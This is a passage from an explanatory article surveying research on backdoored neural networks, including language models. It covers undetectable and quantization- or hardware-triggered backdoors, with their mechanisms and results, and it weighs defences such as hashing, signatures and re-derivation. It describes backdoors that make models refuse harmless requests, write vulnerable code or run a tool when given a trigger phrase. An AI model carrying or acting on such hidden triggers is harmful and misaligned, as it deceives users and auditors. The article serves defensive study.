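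Kalavasis and colleagues prove, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, that their backdoor is white-box undetectable and that nobody can copy its triggers. No 2022 construction achieved both. For language models they also need steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, because a prompt has no spare decimal places to store a key in.

The drawback is that honest developers must obfuscate their models too. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have reasons to do so, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But the open-weight models in common use are not obfuscated this way, and an obfuscated one would immediately attract attention. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use, and Kalavasis and colleagues describe their own constructions as purely theoretical.

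### Hiding the trigger but not the backdoor

Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues set a more modest goal in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues explain in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) that the method builds cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most chatbots. No efficient tester can then find an input that activates the backdoor, even by reading all the weights. But the method does not make the model indistinguishable from a clean one.

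Hashing can keep a trigger secret in a model that anyone can read. Suppose a model stores the hash of its trigger and compares it with the hash of every prompt. An inspector who finds the stored hash cannot recover the trigger from it. Scanners that must find a working trigger before they flag a model would fail, and so would adversarial training, for the same reason. However, an inspector who recognised the hashing circuit could reject the model without learning the trigger.

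### A backdoor covered with noise

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) plant the sparse-direction backdoor of 2022 in image classifiers that are already trained. These classifiers have an encoder that turns an image into a list of numbers, followed by one or more fully connected layers that turn the list into a score for each label. The attack changes only the fully connected layers.

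The attackers pick a few of the encoder's output numbers at random and search for a faint pattern of pixels that raises them in almost any image. This gives a sparse direction s of length 1. They then select some neurons in the next layer and replace each one's weights w with

w̃ = w + η + ξs,

where η is random noise in every entry and ξ is a single random number. An ordinary image has almost no component along s, so the term ξs has little effect. The pixel pattern adds βs to the encoder's output, where β is its strength, and this shifts the neuron's sum by about βξ. If β is 4 and ξ is 0.5, the sum rises by 2. The attackers repeat this through the remaining layers and give the largest ξ in the last layer to the label they want.

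The noise η does nothing for the attack. It is there for the proof, which compares the backdoored model with a reference model that has weights w + η. If we subtract w from both and divide by τ, the standard deviation of the noise, the reference weights follow N(0, I) and the backdoored weights follow

N(0, I + θssᵀ), where θ = σ²/τ²

and σ² is the variance of ξ. Telling these two distributions apart is the Sparse PCA problem from 2022. If that problem is hard, no efficient tester can distinguish the backdoored model from the reference model, even if the tester knows w. The tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but not fast enough to meet the strict cryptographic definition of negligible.

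Choudhary and colleagues also prove that the noise alone cannot create a backdoor if the original model usually scores its top label clearly above the others and the noise is small enough. In their tests, the models with added noise gave the same label as the originals for 97.17% to 99.97% of images.

They planted the backdoor in ConvNet and ResNet-18, which use sliding filters, and in ViT, a vision transformer. The datasets are CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects), SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The last column of the table gives the attack success rate after 20 rounds of fine-tuning on a few hundred clean images. All figures are averages over ten runs.

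| Images | Network | Accuracy before and after the attack | Attack success | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% → 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% → 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% → 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% → 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% → 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% → 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
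| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% → 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% → 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% → 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

Fine-tuning removed the backdoor in some cases but had little effect in others. It can also make a backdoor harder to notice by reversing the drop in accuracy that might have revealed it. One round of fine-tuning raised the CIFAR-10 ConvNet's accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to its original level, while the attack still worked more than 99% of the time.

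Some of the attack's success was not due to the backdoor. On house numbers, the pixel pattern already made the original ConvNet choose the attacker's label 28.6% of the time.

### Do the experiments match the theorem?

Choudhary and colleagues ran three detectors on ten backdoored and ten noise-added models for each of the table's nine rows. They report a mean advantage of 0.12, which is close to blind guessing.

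| Detector | Backdoored models flagged (of 90) | Noise-added models flagged (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE were no better than guessing. UNICORN did somewhat better, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only a few per cent of the time. It still missed 62 of the 90 backdoored models, so it would be a poor detector in practice.

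The accuracy figures are harder to reconcile with the theorem. Noise alone lowered average accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but the full backdoor lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on house numbers by 9.1 points. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, and the proof allows the tester to know the original weights and therefore the original score. Such a tester could usually tell the backdoored ResNet-18 from the noise-added one by running a benchmark. The theorem describes what happens as layers get ever wider, so this result does not refute it, but it suggests that the theorem's guarantee is weak for networks of the size tested. The benchmark would be much less useful against the vision transformers, which lost between 0.2 and 1.4 points.

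### What a clean model should look like

Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored model with a version with added noise instead of the original. Ordinary training would not produce that noisy version. They also point out that the proof depends on ReLU units, while many modern networks use smoother activation functions.

Choudhary and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that the noise-added model gives essentially the same answers as the original, so a reliable detector must classify it as clean. No efficient detector can distinguish it from the backdoored model, so any that flags the backdoored model must also raise false alarms on clean ones.

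Those false alarms may not matter, which would weaken this argument. Suppose a detector flags every classifier that has random noise in some of its final neurons. It would flag the noise-added and backdoored models equally often, as the theorem requires. But hardly anyone publishes harmless models with this kind of noise, so the detector would rarely be wrong. The theorem does not show whether anyone could recognise the noise without the original weights.

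Eggen and colleagues designed a backdoor that needs no added noise. The attacker, who trains the model, inserts an extra layer just before the output. After training, the attacker replaces that layer's weights W with

Ŵ = (L/σ)W, where LLᵀ = σ²I + θvvᵀ.

Here σ² is the variance of the trained weights, v is a sparse direction of length 1, and L is a matrix computed from the second equation. If the entries of W were independent, this would raise the variance along v from σ² to σ² + θ and leave it unchanged in directions perpendicular to v. Trained weights are not independent, so the result is approximate. The attacker then merges the extra layer into the output layer, which restores the usual architecture.

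To make the network mistake ships for trucks, the attacker compares the network's activations on pictures of each and sets v to the direction that best separates them, rather than choosing v at random. Every network that can tell ships from trucks has such a direction, so the attacker only has to strengthen it. The attacker then uses a search to find a faint image pattern that pushes a ship's activations towards those of trucks.

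Eggen and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network, data and labels, including medical images. The trigger worked on 85% to 100% of the images it was meant for, but the same triggers often worked on unaltered networks. For one pair of blood-cell types, the backdoor raised a vision transformer's error rate on triggered images from 0% to 89%. For cars mistaken for trucks, it raised the rate only from 91% to 95%, so the attacker gained little by altering the weights. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by as much as nine points in one network and not at all in several others.

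Eggen and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors, stopping once accuracy had fallen by 5%. Pruning left attack success between 44% and 100%, random noise between 55% and 100%, and clipping large weights between 35% and 100%. Neural Cleanse found none of the backdoors. For one pair of tissue types, clipping cut attack success from 88% to 35%, not far above the 27% that the trigger achieved on a clean network, so their conclusion that none of the defences neutralised the attack is a little too strong. They accept that enough fine-tuning would remove the backdoor, because it would amount to training the model again.

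They conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test would detect the edit. The 2022 proof relies on the difficulty of finding a secret direction among an astronomical number of possibilities. Here, a classifier with ten labels has only 90 ordered pairs of labels, and the inspector can estimate the direction for each. But it is hard to know how much variance an honestly trained network would have had along that direction.

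Eggen and colleagues assume that the inspector has no clean model and cannot train one. Someone with several honestly trained networks of the same kind could start to estimate what is normal. Eggen and colleagues also have no rule for how large θ can be before the change becomes visible.

Both groups leave the encoder unchanged in the final model. A user with enough labelled images could therefore discard the later layers and train new ones, which would remove the planted weights without having to detect them. The image pattern might still sometimes fool the new layers, as it fools clean networks.

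### Hiding a backdoor from unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues prove the strongest result about hiding, but for a narrower class of deep networks. The first layer must have fewer outputs than inputs, and it must be a matrix of random numbers that training never changes. The inputs must be whole numbers within some range, such as pixel values.

The attacker picks a secret list z whose entries are each 1 or −1, and draws each row a of the first layer from the usual bell curve, but under the condition that a·z is almost zero. Adding z to an input then barely changes the first layer's output, so the rest of the network receives nearly the same numbers.

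For example, if the row is (0.7, −0.4, 1.5, 0.4) and z = (1, −1, −1, 1), the input (10, 20, 30, 40) gives 7 − 8 + 45 + 16 = 60. Adding z gives (11, 19, 29, 41), and the output is still 7.7 − 7.6 + 43.5 + 16.4 = 60. Adding z fifty times would not change the output either. The attacker can therefore alter an input heavily and get nearly the same output. This is the reverse of the loan example, where a slightly altered application got a different answer. A system that compares images by their network outputs could then report a false match.

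This backdoor is hard to detect because an honest random matrix almost always has such lists too. Nobody knows an efficient way to find them, but the attacker knows one because they chose it before drawing the matrix. With n inputs and m outputs in the first layer, no tester can have an advantage greater than about

√(m/n),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs this is 0.1, so the tester would win about 55% of the guessing games. More computing power would not help. The bound is also nearly exact, since a simple test achieves an advantage of about this size. It adds up the squares of the weights, and the total tends to be slightly smaller in a backdoored matrix.

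Bogdanov and colleagues also prove that, if lattice problems are hard, outsiders cannot match the attacker, who holds the key. They measure a backdoor's strength by how much closer together the attacker can bring the outputs for two different inputs than an outsider can. The strength grows roughly as 2^(n/m), divided by a factor that depends on the network's size and later layers. By a similar measure, the 2022 Fourier-feature backdoor has a strength of less than one, because outsiders can do better than the attacker.

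The proof about outsiders requires the later layers to keep nearby points close together and distant points apart. ReLU units violate this condition because they turn every negative number into zero, but a variant called leaky ReLU satisfies it. A classifier that turns 100 numbers into ten label scores also violates it, since many different inputs must get the same scores. The undetectability result doesn't need this condition but still requires the frozen random first layer. Chatbots and most image classifiers train their first layer, so neither result covers them.

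A small experiment with pictures of clothing confirmed that the method can work. The network's output for an altered ankle boot was much closer to the output for the original boot than to the output for another boot.

The same secret could also help an honest developer prove who trained a model. The developer would reveal z, and anyone could check that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. Nobody else could have found such a list. Others could then present z as their own, but a zero-knowledge proof would let the developer show that they know z without revealing it.

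### How far the extensions reach

In a further experiment with Collins and colleagues' working version of the Fourier-feature backdoor, the key changed at least 99.9% of the answers in each of the ten settings. But their networks had a single hidden layer, as in the 2022 proof, and they did not test whether the backdoor survives further training. They also point out that someone who logged the inputs might notice the same key recurring, even if the backdoor could not be detected in the model itself.

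| Work | Models covered | What it establishes | Main assumption | Has anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks and language models | White-box undetectable | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist | No |
| Draguns and colleagues | Transformer language models | Nobody can find the trigger, but the backdoor may be visible | The tester has limited computing time | Built from compiled transformer modules |
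| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Looks the same as a noise-added model as layers grow | Sparse PCA is hard | Yes, in nine settings |
| Eggen and colleagues | Image classifiers | Conjectured to be undetectable | The inspector has no clean models | Yes, in 16 settings |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer | Nearly undetectable even with unlimited computing time | None for hiding; hard lattice problems for keeping outsiders out | Yes, in a small experiment |
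| Collins and colleagues | One hidden layer of Fourier features | Working version of a 2022 backdoor | Lattice problems are hard | Yes, with up to 128 inputs |

None of these results proves that a backdoor can be undetectable in an ordinary open-weight chatbot. The closest theoretical result is a proof by Kalavasis and colleagues, which covers only obfuscated models. Choudhary and colleagues come closest in practice, but they tested only image classifiers and do not know whether suitable triggers exist for text. Nobody has shown that searching a chatbot for backdoors is hopeless, though inspectors may still miss some.

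### What changes when the user has a reference copy

These theorems rely on a guessing game in which the tester does not receive the file that an honest developer released. Access to that file makes a great difference for someone who downloads a published model.

Suppose a developer publishes a clean model W, and the tester has its hash from a source they trust. The tester can then follow one rule:

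say "altered" if H(downloaded file) ≠ H(W).

Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the tester's advantage is almost 1 whether the attacker hid the backdoor with obfuscation, a sparse direction, a signature checker or any other method.

This does not contradict the theorems, which concern recognising a backdoor by examining the model itself.

If the attack by Choudhary and colleagues is applied to an already published classifier, the original weights w pass the hash check, but the harmless noise-added version w + η and the backdoored version w + η + ξs both fail. The hash does not show which of the two failed files is dangerous, but the user doesn't need to know, because they can reject both and download the original.

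A model that has been altered on purpose is harder to check. Suppose a volunteer adds noise to a classifier, says this protects the privacy of people in the training data, and publishes the result. The hash will not match the original's, as everyone expects. The user can subtract the original weights, which leaves either η (harmless noise) or η + ξs (noise that covers a backdoor). The proof applies to exactly this case, so if its assumptions hold and the layers are wide enough, the user cannot reliably tell the two apart. A reference copy therefore gives full protection only to users who are willing to run the original.

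Comparing a file's hash with the published hash does not detect a backdoor that the publisher planted, because the published hash is the hash of the backdoored file.

In the Fourier-feature construction and in the one by Bogdanov and colleagues, the attacker chooses the backdoored weights before training starts, so no clean original exists. With the methods of Choudhary and Eggen, the attacker starts from a clean network but never has to show it to anyone. An independent copy of that network would expose the change, but a publisher who trained the network in private may have the only copy.

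## Whether a signature covers the weights that run

Many people run a version of a model that somebody has converted, compressed or combined with other weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches even if everyone involved was honest. The table follows a model from its signed release to the processor that runs it.

| Step | Does the developer's hash still match? | What could replace it |
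|---|---|---|
| Downloading the signed release | Yes | Nothing is needed |
| Converting it to another file format | No | Repeating the conversion and comparing the results |
| Quantizing it | No | Repeating the quantization, if its settings are on record |
| Adding a separate adapter | Yes, for the base model only | A signature on the adapter and a signed statement that pairs the two |
| Merging the adapter into the weights | No | Repeating the merge from both signed files |
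| Splitting the model across processors | Not for any single part | A signed hash for each part |
| Loading it into memory | Only if the check covers the copy in memory | A hash computed on the processor that runs the model |

Re-derivation means repeating a step from the same inputs and comparing the results bit for bit. The idea comes from ordinary software, where independent testers recompile published source code to check the program a distributor ships. Liu and Tsai report that Debian, a version of Linux, can rebuild over 96% of its packages exactly in its own tests.

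Format conversion may be the easiest step to re-derive. Liu and Tsai took the developer's weights for a small Qwen model, ran the converter that a distributor had named, and reproduced the distributor's 16-bit file exactly on a different machine. A newer converter produced the same weights but different descriptive text, so a hash of the whole file would not match, although hashes of the individual matrices would. They tried this on only one repository.

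When a model uses an adapter, a check has to cover the base model, the adapter and the link between them, as Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. Otherwise an attacker could pair a genuine base model with a genuine adapter meant for something else. If the adapter is merged into the base model, the resulting file contains W + D, rounded to the available number of bits. Anyone with both signed files can repeat that sum, but has to round in the same way to get the same bytes.

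Splitting a model across processors doesn't change its weights, but if eight processors each hold an eighth of every matrix, none of them has the whole file to hash. The developer, or whoever splits the model, has to sign hashes of the parts.

### Why two honest quantizations can differ

Quantization is the hardest step to re-derive. Liu and Tsai studied GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. A common 4-bit version handles weights in blocks of 32. Each block has a scale, and each weight becomes a small whole number, its code. In the simplest case,

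weight ≈ scale × code.

A weight of 0.0352 divided by a scale of 0.0100 gives 3.52, which rounds to code 4, but divided by a scale of 0.0101 it gives 3.49, which rounds to code 3. The quantizing program searches for the scale that loses the least accuracy, so a tiny difference in that search can change many codes.

Such differences arise because processors round differently. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it combines the two operations and rounds only once, it gets 0.0088. Engineers call this combination floating-point contraction. In recent versions of llama.cpp, the standard build for Arm processors uses it in this search, but the standard build for x86 processors does not.

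Liu and Tsai quantized one model on both kinds of processor, with all other inputs the same. The output bytes differed in three of the four formats they tried. When they switched contraction off, all four matched. Each program produced the same file every time on its own machine, so the differences were not random.

### Liu and Tsai's 198 repositories

Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 to find out how many published files an outsider could re-derive. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198. To re-derive a file, an outsider needs the source weights, any calibration file used (statistics on how much each weight matters, computed from sample text), the version of the quantizing program, and that program's build environment, including the compiler and processor.

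None of the 198 repositories recorded enough. This was partly inevitable, since GGUF has no standard field for the build environment. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched publishers' descriptions of their models. Nineteen named the version of llama.cpp, but none gave the compiler, the type of processor or the contraction setting used for quantizing. The source weights and calibration data were available for 148 repositories if the public weights of a declared base model count, and for 111 if the repository itself must supply the full-precision file.

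A file can still be reproducible when a record is missing. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four Qwen repositories, all by one publisher who discloses more than most. They compared the weights and ignored descriptive text, such as local file paths.

| What they used | Files reproduced on x86 | Files reproduced on Arm |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher's description, weights and calibration file | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
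| The same, plus the number format of each matrix | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| The same, with contraction off | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The second row matters because a file labelled "4-bit" contains a mixture of formats. This publisher kept some matrices at higher precision, and the choice differed from the program's preset. A checker can read the formats from the quantized file itself. The last row adds nothing on x86 because contraction was already off in the standard build for these files.

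The file that never matched came from an older version of llama.cpp, whose compiled instructions depended on the machine that built it. Liu and Tsai tried six setups and matched at most 170 of the file's 339 matrices. The two further failures on Arm were harmless because they came from a few blocks of zeros that had different codes but the same values.

They tried to recompute the published calibration file by running the same text through the same model, but none of its 186 entries came out identical. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, yet using their version instead of the published one changed 141 of 335 matrices. A publisher therefore has to supply the exact calibration file and its hash.

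Switching contraction off barely reduced quality in Liu and Tsai's test of one model in one format. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a 0.06% increase that is within the margin of error. As of September 2026, a proposal to switch contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open.

### Signing the quantized file

Whoever quantizes a model can sign the result, but this person is usually not the developer and could sign a backdoored copy just as validly. The developer's signature covers only the source weights, so neither signature ties the quantized copy to them.

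A signed statement with both hashes could still be false. Liu and Tsai propose that the person who quantizes a model sign a list of every input: the source hash, the number formats, the calibration file, the build environment, and other parts such as the tokenizer. Independent rebuilders would repeat the work and post their results in a public log. If an honest build can produce only one output, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false claim, and ordinary users only have to look up the result.

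Rebuilding only a sample of the file saves little work against a small edit. If an attacker has altered m of a model's N blocks and a checker rebuilds k blocks chosen at random, the chance of finding an altered one is about

1 − e^(−km/N),

when k is a small share of N. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million of the large blocks that llama.cpp uses. If 100 are altered, the checker has to rebuild about 810,000 of them for a 95% chance of success. If only one is altered, the checker has to rebuild 95% of the model.

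Re-derivation also does not check the quality of the inputs. If the source weights contain a backdoor, an honest rebuilder reproduces it and reports a match. The same is true if somebody chose the calibration text to do harm.

### How much tampering can hide among rounding differences

If the build environment is unknown, a rebuilt file may differ from the published one even if nobody tampered with either. A checker has to judge whether the differences look like rounding or tampering. Liu and Tsai measured both kinds of difference in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. In two honest Arm builds of the 4-bit file, 0.22% of the weights differed, typically by 0.014σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights in a matrix. Changing a weight's code by one step typically moved the weight by 0.27σ, about twenty times as far.

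They therefore counted the weights that had moved by more than 0.1σ. Across five pairs of honest builds, the share was at most 0.19%, so they flagged any model above that level. This caught every model in which at least 0.2% of weights had been moved by one step at random. An attacker could still make about two million edits to the model's 1.1 billion 4-bit weights without being flagged. If the checker knows that the only uncertainty is the contraction setting on one type of processor, the detection limit drops to 0.02%.

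Tanveer's edit changed a share of Phi-2's weights about a thousandth the size of the 0.2% floor. Edits to so few weights often have to be large, however, and Liu and Tsai had a second test for large changes. No weight differed by more than 2.36σ between honest builds, and in their trials, moving a single weight to the far end of its range usually exceeded this. To pass both tests, an attacker has to change few weights, and each only slightly.

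A targeted edit can meet both conditions. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final internal state h by a row of numbers E that belongs to the token:

score = h·E.

Suppose h has 1,500 entries with an average size of 2, and an attacker moves each entry of E by 0.001 in whichever direction raises the score. The score rises by 1,500 × 2 × 0.001 = 3 points, even though each change is tiny. Liu and Tsai used this method to make the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". No weight moved by more than 0.1σ, and neither test detected the edit. The edit also worked on a second prompt but failed on a third, where it was meant to make the model complete "two plus two equals" incorrectly.

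They conclude that checkers should rely on exact re-derivation, which would reveal this edit as easily as any other. Their results support this for new files whose publishers record the settings. For most files already on Hugging Face, the settings are missing, so the sensible choice for a cautious user is to quantize the signed original themselves. This takes some compute and disk space but removes the need to trust whoever made the quantized copy.

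### Weights that misbehave only after quantization

Quantizing the original yourself does not help if the developer has prepared it to turn harmful when quantized. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built such models for GGUF. In the simplified example above, with a scale of 0.01, every weight between 0.025 and 0.035 gets code 3, so an attacker can move a weight anywhere in that range without changing the quantized model. With billions of weights, this gives enough freedom to make the full-precision model behave quite differently from the quantized one.

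The attacker first trains a harmful model and works out how quantization would round its weights. They then train the full-precision weights to behave well again, while keeping each one in a range that should still round to the same code. In GGUF, the scale of a block depends on all its weights together, so the attacker can only estimate these ranges, but Egashira and colleagues found that estimates were good enough.

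They made a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B for each of three kinds of harm. The table compares the clean model with the altered ones before and after 4-bit quantization.

| Measure | Clean model, full precision | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
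| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

The altered coding model looked safer than the clean one until it was quantized. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell only slightly, from 65.7% before quantization to 64.6% after. Egashira and colleagues also made versions in which the alteration took effect in nine GGUF formats at once, though the effect was usually weaker.

Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a smaller model with 500 million weights and did not get a working attack. They call the run preliminary, so it is weak evidence that the attack is hard to reproduce.

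The developer's signature is valid in this attack, and re-derivation confirms that the quantization was done faithfully. But testing the quantized model can reveal the attack, because quantization is the only trigger. If a model mentioned McDonald's in 87% of its answers, a tester would notice within a few questions. The mistake is to test the full-precision version and assume that the quantized one behaves the same way. An attacker could still combine quantization with a secret phrase, which would make testing as hard as it is for any other backdoor.

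Another defence is to add random noise to the weights before quantizing them, which pushes many out of the ranges the attacker chose. Egashira and colleagues found that this restored normal code security, but the right amount of noise depended on the model. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 suited Qwen2.5-3B, while Llama-3.1-8B needed only 0.0001 and lost quality at the higher level. Nobody has a rule for choosing the amount in advance. *ReQOR* (2026) instead tries to repair the internal changes that quantization causes on ordinary inputs, without examples of the attack.

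These defences conflict with re-derivation. A noisy or repaired file no longer matches the standard quantization of the source, so anyone who rebuilt it from the source would find a mismatch. Whoever applied the defence would have to publish the noise or the repair procedure along with the other settings.

### Identical weights on different hardware

A model file can match its expected hash and still behave differently on different hardware. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), the security company CertiK loaded the same altered version of Qwen2.5-14B on a Mac and on an NVIDIA A100, a processor common in data centres. Both copies had the same SHA-256 hash. When somebody typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, the copy on the Mac opened Calculator, while the copy on the A100 replied politely.

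The difference came from extremely small numbers. CertiK asked both machines to double 4,096 numbers, each either 2⁻¹³⁰ or −2⁻¹³⁰. The A100 got every answer right, while the Mac always returned zero. Either result is negligible in ordinary use, but later calculations can magnify the gap. For example, multiplying by 2¹²⁹ turns 2⁻¹²⁹ into 1 but leaves zero unchanged. CertiK taught the model to request a tool, then trained part of the network to suppress that request. The suppression worked on the A100 but not on the Mac.

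This demonstration used a harmless program, and CertiK sells security services. *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) gives more systematic evidence for the same kind of attack. Its attack exploits the fact that the order of additions affects rounding. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 if the computer adds from left to right, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Different processors add in different orders, so the same model produces slightly different internal numbers on each.

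Loose and colleagues trained one adapter to amplify these differences into a clear signal and a second to act on it, then merged both into the weights. On an A100, their version of Qwen3-8B wrote vulnerable code in 49.0% of test cases. On an H200, a newer NVIDIA processor, it did so in 15.7%, not far above the 11.8% for a version without the second adapter. An auditor who tested the model only on an H200 could easily miss the problem.

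In a related experiment, a Qwen3-4B model marked its answers with an invisible character to show which processor it was running on. Either running the model in 32-bit arithmetic or setting the smallest 10% of weights to zero reduced the share of prompts with correct markers on both processors from 100% to below 1%. Loose and colleagues did not test these defences against an attacker who had prepared for them, or on the model that wrote vulnerable code.

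A backdoor can also be split between the weights and the hardware. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, which changes the weights of at most three neurons so that they react strongly to a trigger. A circuit hidden in the chip detects the reaction and forces the wrong answer. The simplest version misclassified every triggered image on the malicious chip, but the altered model alone misclassified less than 1% of them. Hashing the weights would not reveal the malicious chip.

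In all three attacks, someone prepares the weights beforehand, so a trustworthy signed original protects against them. For models from less trusted sources, auditors need to test on the hardware and software that will run the model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* describes software that may make this easier by reproducing the exact output of several NVIDIA processors without the same hardware. An auditor could perhaps use it to see how a model would behave on a processor they don't own, though detecting CertiK's attack this way would also require software that exactly reproduces the Mac's arithmetic.

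### Hashing a terabyte at load

Checking the file each time a server starts would catch any change made on disk since the download. The cost depends on the size of the model. At 2 gigabytes a second, hashing a 1-terabyte model takes

1,000 GB ÷ 2 GB/s = 500 seconds,

or just over eight minutes. That hardly matters to a company that restarts its servers once a month, but it does to a service that starts new copies whenever demand rises. Real speeds can be lower. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, report that hashing GPT2-XL, with about 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds. If each weight took four bytes, that is about a quarter of a gigabyte a second, and a terabyte would take more than an hour.

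A standard hash such as SHA-256 is slow because each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors can't speed it up. Tree hashing removes this restriction by hashing many blocks separately and then combining the results in pairs, as the public logs for signatures do. Sixteen processor cores that each manage 2 gigabytes a second would hash the terabyte in about 31 seconds. The root of the tree differs from the ordinary hash of the file, so the developer has to sign the root.

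A tree also makes updates cheap. If a model has 128 layers and somebody fine-tunes one, the user has to hash that layer again and then recompute only seven combined hashes. Gan and Ghodsi also use lattice hashing, which adds the hashes of the blocks together:

H = h(1, M₁) + h(2, M₂) + … + h(k, Mₖ),

where Mᵢ is block i and the sum is taken entry by entry, with overflow discarded. To replace a block, the user subtracts its old hash and adds the new one. Each hash includes the block's position, because otherwise an attacker could swap two blocks without changing the total.

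Both methods suit graphics processors (GPUs), which run large models and can do thousands of small calculations at once. Gan and Ghodsi hashed models on the GPU up to 269 times as fast as their baseline on an ordinary processor. That speedup would cut the 500 seconds above to about two, but this is a rough estimate because the figure is a best case from a different setup. Spoczynski and Melara claim that hashing takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which is more than a terabyte a second. Few real systems are likely to reach that speed, because it is around the full memory speed they give for a GPU. At either speed, reading the model from disk would take longer than hashing it.

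Hashing the weights after they reach the GPU also closes a security gap. Usually the main processor checks the file and then sends it to the GPU, and an attacker could change the weights in between. Some systems save time by sending weights straight from disk to the GPU, and hashing them there means they don't have to go through the main processor to be checked.

The check is still only as reliable as the software that performs it. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user's system is secure. Spoczynski and Melara want to use the hardware itself to attest to the check, but they list this as a future capability that depends on new Intel technology.

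### Changes after the check

An attacker can change a model's weights in memory after the model passes the signature check at load. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) demonstrated this in *Hands Off* with a small language model and a malicious Python library. After the program loaded the model, the library used ROME, the method behind PoisonGPT, to change a fact by editing the weights in GPU memory. The model then answered the same question differently, although the file on disk had not changed. A Rowhammer attack would have a similar effect without any malicious software inside the program that runs the model.

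The operator can repeat the hash while the model is running. If a check takes two seconds, hourly checks use less than 0.1% of the GPU's time. But an attacker could alter the weights just after one check and restore them before the next. A library inside the same program could time this precisely, because it can detect when a check begins. Checking at random times helps against an attacker who can't detect the checks.

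Hashing the weights also misses attacks that change the answers without changing the weights. A malicious library could add an adapter, alter the activations between layers, or rewrite the reply before the user sees it. An attacker who can run code inside the server therefore has little need to edit the weights, except to evade tools that look for more obvious interference.

Stojaczyk and Tinoco's company, Stealthium, sells a monitoring tool that traces each operation on the GPU back to the Python code that requested it. It can show that an unexpected library is modifying the weights, which a hash alone cannot. Operators can also reduce the risk by checking the hashes of the libraries as well as the weights before the model loads. In April 2026, attackers published two versions of `lightning`, a widely used machine-learning library, that stole passwords and keys as soon as a program imported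 the library.

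## What a signature leaves unproved about training

Even if the signature is valid, the key belongs to the developer, and the weights in memory match the signed hash, the model can still contain a backdoor. The developer may have planted it, an insider or thief may have signed backdoored weights with the developer's key, or somebody may have slipped poisoned text into an honest developer's training data.

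Snoogle, the dishonest supplier in the loan example, can sign its backdoored model like any other. If the bank later discovers the backdoor, the signature is evidence against Snoogle, which should deter a company with a reputation to lose. But the deterrent depends on somebody finding the backdoor, and Snoogle can choose one that is very hard to find.

### Stolen keys and insiders

A signature made with a stolen key is mathematically the same as a genuine one, so checking the signature cannot expose the theft. There seems to be no public report of anyone signing a model with a stolen key, though so few models are signed that thieves have had little reason to try.

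A developer can make theft harder by splitting the key among three people and requiring any two of them to sign. If a thief has a 1% chance of compromising each person, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

This protects much less against an insider who alters the weights before anyone signs. The other two people see only a hash, which looks equally random for a clean model and an edited one. They need a way to check that the weights came from the training run.

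A dated public log limits the damage when someone steals a signing key. If the theft happens on 1 March and the developer notices on 1 June, signatures logged before March remain credible, because the thief can't insert an entry with an earlier date. Without the log, the thief could backdate a forged signature, and users would have to doubt everything the developer had ever signed with that key.

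### An honest developer with poisoned data

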